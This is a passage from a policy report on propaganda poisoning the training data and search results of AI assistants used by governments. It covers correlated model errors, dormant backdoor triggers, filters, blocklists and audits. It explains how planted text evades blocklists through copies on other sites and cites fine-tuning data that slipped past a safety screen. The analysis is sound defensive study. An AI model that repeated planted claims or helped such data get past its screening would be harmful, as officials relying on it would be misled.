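Sharing errors also increases the risk by a smaller factor when errors are common. If each cabinet has a 25 percent chance of accepting the claim and errors are independent, the chance that ten or more accept it is 1.4 percent. If the cabinets share a single outcome on 30 percent of questions, that chance rises to about 8 percent, roughly six times as high. When each cabinet's chance of accepting the claim is only 5 percent, the same amount of sharing makes ten or more acceptances over a million times as likely.

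### How often do different models make the same mistake?

The 30 percent figure is an assumption, but research on models can help to test it. In the example, it equals the correlation between any two cabinets' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two always fail together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how this correlation determines the chance that two models accept the same false claim:

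P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If both error rates are 5 percent, the chance of both errors occurring is 0.25 percent when the errors are independent and about 1.7 percent when their correlation is 0.3.

One test used true and false statements on 15 models that anyone can download. The correlation was about 0.25 for the models' text answers. The test also used probes, which are simple programs that read a model's internal activity to judge whether it treats a statement as true. With one kind of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families.

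Pairing models from different families hardly reduced shared errors, however. Both models accepted 9.8 percent of false claims in same-family pairs, compared with 8.9 percent in mixed pairs. With another kind of probe, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. Shared errors depend on each model's own error rate as well as on how correlated their errors are, so a ministry that chooses a less accurate second model for variety may gain nothing.

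Other studies find higher correlations. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, for instance on whether one followed from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli expresses this as an effective number of independent votes:

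effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

This gives about 2.2 for nine models (k = 9) and about three for twenty cabinets with a correlation of 0.3. The nine models all agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on about 29 of them, or one in eleven. "Wrong" here means that they disagreed with most of 100 human judges, and the test deliberately included many pairs on which people were divided.

Spiro reports the highest figure, an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. But Spiro calculated the errors by subtracting the same outcome from each model's forecast, which by itself makes them correlate. Two models that always answered "50 percent" would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. The figure therefore can't replace the 30 percent in the example.

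When models get the same question wrong, they tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87 percent agreement among failing models on legal questions, which are closer to government work. A majority vote of fifteen models got 84.3 percent of those questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 percent, but an official would not have known which one to believe.

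Correlations between pairs of models still can't show how often all the models in a group fail on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this and tests it on 67 models from 21 developers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2 percent, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. An error in the answer key would make every model look wrong at once, so some of the 17 may not be real failures.

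In the cabinet example, suppose the chance of error varies smoothly from one question to the next, instead of coming from common draws, and follows a beta distribution, a standard model for such variation. With the same 5 percent average and the same correlation of 0.3, the chance that ten or more cabinets accept the claim is 2.5 percent, close to the earlier 1.5 percent. But the chance that all twenty accept it falls from 1.5 percent to about one in 5,600. The measured correlations therefore support a rough estimate of the chance that at least half the cabinets accept the claim much better than an estimate of the chance that all of them do.

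None of these studies used planted text or let the models search the web. The Global Disinformation Index did test live searches. Claude and Mistral failed at similar rates in that test, but not necessarily on the same questions. The share of questions on which both present a claim as true could be anywhere from zero to 20 percent, and would be about 7 percent if their errors were independent.

### Does a shared model mean a shared answer?

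Even one model doesn't give everyone the same answer. Mistral's answers about the village of Volnoye changed from one attempt to the next, so if twenty ministries had each asked it once, some would probably have received a false answer and others a sound one.

Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, measured this variation in 60,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked each service the same 200 questions 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States. Each question called for a list, on subjects such as health, science and products. Two answers to the same question from the same service named different first items 32 percent of the time. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity of two lists averaged 0.69 within a service and about 0.51 between services. Changing the country made much less difference on average.

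Some of this variation arises after the search. Two ChatGPT answers that used the same search query and cited the same sites still had a similarity of only 0.82. Differences in how ministries word their questions and which version of the model they use would add more variation. Language matters too, as the audit of answers about the Latvian election showed.

Different services also cite mostly different pages. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) lists 26,266 distinct sources cited by ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini. The separate totals for the four services add up to 27,264, which is 998 more, so at most 3.8 percent of the sources appeared in more than one service. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) reports that even Google's own AI Overviews and ordinary search results shared only 18 percent of their sources on average.

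But different pages can carry the same false story, so copying it across many sites could help a campaign. Two ministries might read it on two Pravda sites and take the copies for separate reports. Most services also share some sources. In *Answer Bubbles* (2026), Wikipedia was the most cited site in all three search systems tested, appearing for 49 percent of queries in OpenAI's search and 28 percent in Google's AI Overviews. A false claim that survived on Wikipedia could therefore reach users of both.

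AI services may use slightly more of the same sites when a topic is obscure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Shift*, asked AI services to compare famous brands, such as Nike and Adidas, and less famous ones, such as two makers of coffee equipment. The overlap in the sites the services used was about one percentage point higher for the less famous brands, probably because fewer sites discuss them. The same would be true of a minor port or a village, but nobody has tested the effect on political topics.

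Thirty percent seems too high a rate of common draws on ordinary questions when twenty governments use different products and languages. It is more plausible for questions about an invented event that only one campaign has described, because every search that finds anything will find the same story.

### A well-covered question, an obscure one and a crisis

The table applies the estimate to three kinds of question, assuming that the campaign has targeted each one and that all twenty cabinets ask it. The 20 percent figure was measured in one model. The 34 percent in the last row is Mistral's result for data-void topics, used here as a guess for a crisis. All the other inputs are guesses.

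| Question | Answer presents the claim as true | Staff miss it | Chance for each cabinet | Questions with a common draw | Ten or more cabinets accept it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well covered | 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 30% | At most 0.03% |
| Obscure | 20% | 25% | 5% | 30% | 0.08–1.5% |
| First hours of a crisis | 34% | 50% | 17% | 60% | 10–12% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether staff checks fail separately or together. This matters a lot for an obscure question but makes no difference in the crisis example. There, half of the checks fail even when they fail separately, which is enough to mislead about ten cabinets whenever the shared answer is false.

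On a well-covered question, such as whether to renew sanctions on Russia, a false claim has to compete with what the model learned in training and with many reliable pages. To test how much retrieved text can change GPT-4o's rankings of products and services, Chen and colleagues swapped the names of two of them throughout the text. The rankings moved by an average of 2.6 places for well-known subjects and 4.6 for obscure ones. However, shuffling the retrieved passages moved them almost as much, by 2.3 and 4.2 places. Most of the movement may therefore come from instability in the model's rankings, which would also make it harder for a campaign to give every cabinet the same false answer.

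On well-covered subjects, a slant is a greater concern than a false claim because staff are less likely to notice it. The table doesn't cover slant, since nobody has measured how often planted text slants a live answer. If planted text did shift a widely used model's weights, it would affect the advice given to every cabinet using that model, though the effect could be smaller than the ordinary variation between answers.

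Obscure questions are the easiest for a campaign to target, but few governments will ask them. Control of Volnoye matters to Ukraine's neighbours and to the countries that arm Ukraine. In the invented case of Tarvona, perhaps three agriculture ministries buy grain through the port. The most likely harm is to one or two governments to which the subject matters a great deal, and the twenty-cabinet figure doesn't reflect that.

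In a crisis, twenty cabinets might ask AI systems the same question on the same morning, before reporters have checked the story. Developers' safeguards may not stop those systems from repeating a false claim. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Google and Microsoft had announced election safeguards the month before their assistants repeated the false accusation against James Talarico. This was one story about a domestic candidate, and the article gives no failure rate.

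The 60 percent figure for common draws in a crisis could be too high. Search results change by the hour, so an official who asks at eight may get a different answer from one who asks at eleven. Governments also have embassies and intelligence services that don't rely on the same web pages, although their reports may arrive after the first briefing.

### One-to-many risk and dormant poisoning

Hershkovitz's memorandum extends its one-to-many argument by warning of "synchronized distortions that no single sector can detect in isolation". The twenty-cabinet calculation supports the claim that distortions could be synchronised, since a common source makes simultaneous failure far more likely. But the argument starts with a resource that is already poisoned. Planted text must first get past filters, duplicate removal and post-training, and the memorandum has no measurements of its own to show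 how often it would.

The warning about detection is less convincing for public models. Any researcher can question a model that twenty governments share, and finding one fault there is easier than finding twenty separate faults in private systems. Once someone finds the fault, the developer can correct it for most users at once, though governments running downloaded copies would have to replace them. Knowing what to ask is difficult, because auditors have no reason to test every small port in the world.

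The memorandum also warns of dormant poisoning, in which planted behaviour stays hidden until a trigger appears during a crisis. In most of the examples, the trigger is something that a machine would detect through its sensors, such as a visual pattern on enemy vehicles or radio interference that occurs only in war. These examples don't show that a web page could plant hidden behaviour in a ministry's AI assistant.

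To plant a backdoor in a language model through the web, a state would have to predict the words officials will type in a future crisis, so a codename chosen on the day would not work as a trigger. The planted behaviour would also have to survive post-training and get into each new model, since governments may replace theirs before the crisis.

A more plausible danger is a false claim that needs no trigger. A model could learn one about Tarvona that nobody notices for years because nobody asks about the port. If a blockade then made the port important, many governments could ask about it within hours and get the same false background. The claim would have to survive the same training steps as any other planted claim.

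Hershkovitz concludes that dormant attacks create a "deterrence deficit", because a government can't threaten to punish an attack it hasn't detected. That reasoning applies better to a hidden backdoor than to a campaign on public websites. France exposed the Pravda network in 2024, but exposure didn't stop the publisher, and the network kept growing.

The memorandum's claims about crises draw partly on the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), an opinion article in which Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, urges the United States to poison its adversaries' military AI. Conti gives hypothetical examples rather than evidence that such attacks work, and says that an insider, such as a compromised engineer, would have the best chance of success. Using an insider is very different from publishing articles and waiting for developers to collect them.

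Hershkovitz also argues that suspicion of poisoning can itself do harm, because leaders may delay decisions or abandon useful tools. This effect doesn't depend on any planted text reaching a model. If it is real, exaggerated reports about a campaign could do some of the intended damage even if the campaign failed.

### Would the text reach the sponsor's own models?

Planted text could probably also change models built in the country that planted it, because every developer can collect text from the open web. A developer in Moscow can download the English Pravda pages that DFRLab found in Common Crawl as easily as one in California. This is an inference from how developers collect data, since nobody has published a test of whether such text has changed a model in the country that planted it.

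A sponsor could give its own developers a list of sites to exclude, but that would reveal the operation to more people and miss copies of the text on other sites. Such copies made up most of the Chinese state wording that Waight and colleagues traced. The sponsor may also want to keep the text so that models at home repeat the official account.

Retrieval could also return the planted text to the government that sponsored it. A Russian trade official might ask an assistant about Volnoye and receive the defence ministry's false claim, restated as fact. The army would know the claim was false, but the trade official might not. An Israeli official using a public assistant could likewise receive an argument from a website that Israel pays for, with no sign of where it came from.

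Conti warns that adversaries may retaliate with poisoning of their own, and that the United States is especially exposed because it relies on open and commercial datasets. Conti doesn't consider whether data a country plants could also reach its own AI systems, but recommends choosing military targets and sparing civilian systems. An insider in a weapons laboratory might be able to do that, but someone who publishes a false story on the open web can't choose which governments' models will be trained on it. The sponsor's allies could be among the twenty cabinets that accept the story.

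## Which defences have been tested, and what do they miss?

Developers and governments have several defences against planted text, but few published tests show how well these work. In the most direct test, the Global Disinformation Index blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches. Claude almost stopped finding them, but how often it agreed with the claims they spread did not detectably change. The evidence on defences comes from the developers of one open model, tests of commercial models and official guidance. None of it shows how a defence performs inside a government.

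### Filtering the training data

Filtering matters most before training, because a developer can't easily remove a claim that a model has already learned. The clearest public example of filtering for propaganda is TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model from the Latvian company Tilde. *TildeOpen LLM* describes the approach as new, as far as its developers know. They blocked listed web addresses, including those of the Pravda network, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian text, so they removed whole topics from it, such as war and history. This removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents, and Russian remained the fifth-largest human language in the training data.

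The developers tested the finished model on grammar, reading comprehension, exam questions and translation. It did well on several of these tests, but none measures political slant. They ran no bias or safety evaluation, and they warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. They also did not train a second copy without the filter for comparison, because training the first took about 1.5 million hours of processor time. As a result, nobody can tell whether removing the 5 percent made any difference. It would take less computing to train one copy of a small model further on the removed documents and another on the Russian documents that were kept, then compare their answers. Waight and colleagues did something similar with Chinese state news.

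The developers applied the topic filter only to Russian because, they say, text in their other 33 languages comes from countries where people can express a range of views. That is more convincing for German or Latvian than for Serbian, because government-controlled outlets supply an unusually large share of the Serbian text in open datasets. A Pravda article translated into Serbian would only have to get past the ordinary quality filters and the address lists, which miss copies on other sites.

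Graf and colleagues propose three further filters for comments that a propagandist leaves under other people's articles, but they did not test them. Current filters score a whole page at once, so a planted comment can get through if the article is good.

- A developer could strip out comments, or filter them separately from the article.
- It could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account.
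- It could compare copies of a page from different dates and treat newly added comments as riskier.

The first two defences would also discard or downgrade honest discussion. The third would flag a lot of innocent text, because people often add comments to ordinary pages. None of them would stop a state from publishing propaganda on its own site, where it writes the main article itself.

Website owners could help by requiring people to log in or limiting how fast they can post. Many pages with comments run on a few platforms, such as WordPress, so a change to one platform would protect many sites. But a determined attacker can adapt. Graf and colleagues assume that attackers can run publicly released filters on their own text before posting it. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) show in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that harmful fine-tuning data can pass a screening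 system similar to those Anthropic uses.

### Blocking sites in search results

The Global Disinformation Index tested an exclusion list by comparing 34 pairs of matched answers from Claude, with one answer in each pair using the list and one not. The 191 sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers without the list and one of the 34 with it. Ten answers without the list and 13 with it agreed with the claim, which the Index considers too few to show a difference.

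A standard formula gives the margin of error for the gap between two percentages:

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of answers that agreed (10/34 and 13/34), and n is the number of answers in each group. The margin is about 22 percentage points, but the gap between the groups is only 9, so the list could have lowered or raised agreement substantially and the test could have missed it. An auditor would need about 340 answers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 38 to 28 percent. That number assumes the answers are independent, and repeated answers to the same question would provide less information.

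The test does show that removing the listed sites doesn't always stop Claude from agreeing with a claim. With the list in place, at least ten answers agreed with the claim, but only one answer had a listed site in its search results, so at least nine agreed without one. The most likely explanation is that other sites carried the same stories. Claude could also have learned a claim in training or followed the wording of the question. Some of the claims were also contested rather than plainly false.

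Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes how such copying works. Propagandists falsely claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had used stolen aid to buy a casino hotel in Cyprus, a villa in Tuscany and a superyacht. The stories spread through fringe outlets until searches for those properties led to the false claims. Several chatbots then repeated them as fact.

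A list has to be almost complete to stop a widely copied story. If a story is on m sites and the list has a chance c of including each one, the chance that at least one copy remains is:

P(a copy remains) = 1 − cᵐ

In an invented example, a list includes 95 percent of the sites that spread propaganda. If 20 propaganda sites carry the same story, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one copy is still available. This calculation assumes that the list misses sites independently, but a list-maker who finds one site in a network will often find the rest. The copies most likely to remain are on ordinary sites that nobody would think to list.

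Blocking a site can make its false claims harder to recognise. Suppose a list blocks the invented state's site about the port of Tarvona, but a shipping newsletter has repeated the site's story about the closed grain terminal, so the assistant cites the newsletter instead. An official who might have distrusted an obscure foreign news site has less reason to distrust a trade publication.

If the list removes every copy, the best result is that the assistant reports finding nothing. But the data void remains, and a new site can fill it.

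Publishing a correction may not be enough either. In March 2026, fake videos showed two rock singers criticising Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. Armenian fact-checkers exposed them. Months later, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026, *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*) asked four AI assistants whether internationally famous artists had criticised Pashinyan. In 11 of 24 answers, the assistants confidently said yes. The videos may not have caused all these errors, because the question was broader than the videos and Claude named a different musician in one answer. The journalists could not find any criticism by that musician.

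Many assistants do not block outlets even when the law restricts them. The EU has blocked RT and Sputnik since 2022. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) describes tests by Reporters Without Borders in June and August. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok reproduced material from sanctioned outlets on request, without consistently mentioning the sanctions. Gemini and Mistral's Vibe reproduced it only after repeated requests. Only Meta AI refused, which shows that blocking is technically possible. The testers asked for this material, however, so the results don't show how often the assistants would offer it unprompted.

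### What official guidance covers

In May 2025, security agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025), joint guidance for organisations that use AI, including government departments. It mainly covers tampering. In one attack it describes, someone buys expired web addresses that a dataset still points to and puts new material there. For one dataset, this could cost as little as $60. The guidance recommends recording a digital fingerprint of each file, so that anyone who downloads it later can check that nobody has changed it.

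Fingerprints and digital signatures do little against planted text, because a Pravda article is misleading from the day it appears. A signature would only confirm that the developer had received the article exactly as its publisher wrote it.

The guidance calls lists of trusted sites "ad-hoc and insufficient". It suggests that developers who use web text rely on consensus instead, for example by accepting a picture's caption only if many sites carry it. An attacker would then have to plant the caption on many sites. But the Pravda network already puts the same stories on dozens of sites, so a simple count would make its claims look better supported. A consensus rule can work only if it counts independent sources, and it is hard to tell which sites are independent.

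Another suggestion is to combine several models, so that poisoned data affects only some of them. The guidance includes no test of this against propaganda, and different models often share the same mistakes.

The guidance is more useful to a ministry on what to ask suppliers. It recommends that buyers seek a formal certificate that a model's training data contains no "known" compromised material. It also calls filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and says developers should ideally explain how they filter their data and provide test results. A certificate about known material wouldn't cover a false story that nobody has noticed. A ministry would learn more from test results, but even TildeOpen's developers, who describe their propaganda filter unusually openly, provide none for it.

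Banerjee and Aarne wrote in *AI Integrity* (2026) that no framework yet gives concrete advice on protecting models from hidden changes. They want the US government to draw up voluntary technical standards and organise exercises in which security companies try to poison leading models. These exercises could provide the measurements that the 2025 guidance lacks, especially if the companies tried to plant beliefs as well as backdoors.

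But Banerjee and Aarne consider political bias the least worrying form of attack, because they think standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily. This is plausible for a model that praises the Chinese government in answer to many questions, but less so for one that is unfair to a single small port, because no standard evaluation is likely to ask about the port. TildeOpen's developers also report that no standard test of political bias exists for their model's main languages.

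### Auditing the assistants that officials use

A government can look for slant without knowing what is in a model's training data. In Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor*, for example, auditors ask a model the same question in several languages, then check whether each answer matches the facts they have researched and whether the answer changes with the language. They need both checks because a model can give the same wrong answer in every language.

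Policy Genome, which sells such audits, ran 23 of them in September 2026. In two of three rounds, the Chinese model Qwen3.7 Plus, running without web search, confirmed in Russian that Romania had annulled an election but denied it in English and Romanian. An official who asked in only one language would not have seen the contradiction.

Another audit asked GPT-5.6 Sol about Russian interference in France. All three of its French answers left out attacks on possible candidates for the 2027 election, while its English, German and Russian answers mentioned them. The question did not name an election year, which may partly explain the omission. Comparing the languages still revealed a gap that someone reading only the French answers would have missed.

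A difference between a model's answers in two languages does not prove that someone planted text. Grok 4.6 called Marine Le Pen's party pro-Russian in Ukrainian but rejected the label in French, where it used a narrower meaning of the term. It acknowledged the party's ties to Russia in both languages. On two questions about American elections, Policy Genome confirmed no meaningful difference between languages in any of the seven models it tested.

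A ministry could run the same checks on the subjects its officials ask about. It would need to repeat each question, because an assistant's answers vary. If a false answer appears in a fraction f of attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is:

P(seen) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If an assistant gives a false answer one time in five, asking once has a 20 percent chance of revealing it, and asking eight times has an 83 percent chance. The audit should use the ministry's own product and settings, because a public version may search different pages. The ministry should also keep the questions secret, since a propagandist who saw them would know which subjects to write about.

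An audit also needs to record sources. Policy Genome found Russian state or state-linked media in the search results for 14 of 98 Russian answers and none of the 98 matching English ones. It points out that a page's presence in the results does not prove that the model used it. The links shown to a user can also leave out pages that the model did use. A government could therefore require its supplier to keep a log of every page the assistant retrieves. If researchers later exposed a false research institute, officials could search the log for briefings that might have relied on it. The log could not cover claims that the model learned in training.

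Even with auditing, officials need to check claims against evidence from outside the web, for example by calling Tarvona's harbour office. They can't check every sentence this way, so it makes sense to start with recent events, obscure places and claims from a single source, which are the easiest to fake. To spot a slant, they need someone who knows the subject and has not used the same assistant.

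### Who decides what counts as propaganda?

Every filter requires someone to decide which media or subjects to exclude, and that choice also shapes the advice a government gets. If a ministry asks TildeOpen about Soviet history, it gets an answer from a model whose developers filtered out much of the Russian-language writing on history, including honest scholarship. The developers acknowledge that their strict filtering may lose social and cultural nuances. When many governments use the same model, its filter's omissions affect them all, so a defence against a foreign state's bias can spread the developer's bias just as widely.

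People who make exclusion lists have their own interests and opponents. The Global Disinformation Index describes its exclusion list as its core output, although it reported a result on Claude that did not help its case. The US government used an immigration policy to ban the organisation's chief executive, Clare Melford, from travelling to the United States, and a federal court has since stayed that policy, according to a July 2026 post by the organisation. One government may therefore regard an exclusion list as censorship while another regards it as a security measure.

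The breadth of a blocklist also matters. Wikipedia's article *Global Disinformation Index* reports that in 2022 the organisation gave a high-risk rating for disinformation to a third of the Italian news sites it evaluated. Blocking sites with that rating could remove much of a country's press from a ministry's searches. The list in the Claude test was narrower, because it was meant to cover sites that the Index attributes to hostile states. It is usually easier to check who runs a site than whether its journalism is risky.

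The NSA guidance advises developers to remove misleading information from training data, but it also cites a US executive order that requires government AI systems to be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". A developer that removed a political subject from its data to follow the advice could be accused of violating the order.

TildeOpen's developers reply that unfiltered data is not neutral either. In Russia, publicly opposing the war in Ukraine can lead to a prison sentence of up to 15 years, and the law also punishes favourable speech about LGBT people. Russian-language text on these subjects therefore leans heavily towards the state's view. This is a good argument for correcting the imbalance, but a weaker one for deleting the subjects, because deletion also removes dissenting writing. A developer could instead add more independent reporting in Russian, though it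 might have to pay publishers that block AI crawlers.

An assistant that retrieves sources can label one instead of removing it, an approach the Global Disinformation Index also accepts. An analyst who wants to know what Moscow is saying about a ceasefire needs to read TASS, the Russian state news agency. A refusal like Meta AI's would make that harder, whereas a label would let the analyst read the article and know who published it. Users can also see and dispute a label, but they may never learn that a page is missing.

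Labelling still depends on someone's judgement, as the changed classification of the US Agency for Global Media showed. A label on TASS also doesn't carry over to sites that copy its text, and an official may cut the label when shortening a note. The AI assistants that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues audited rarely labelled such sources.

These problems are easier to correct in search than in training. Leaving a subject out of training affects every user, and the developer can't fully reverse it without further training. A block or label in search can differ between users and change within a day. For example, a foreign ministry could turn off its exclusion list for analysts who follow Russian media and leave it on for an official asking about grain.
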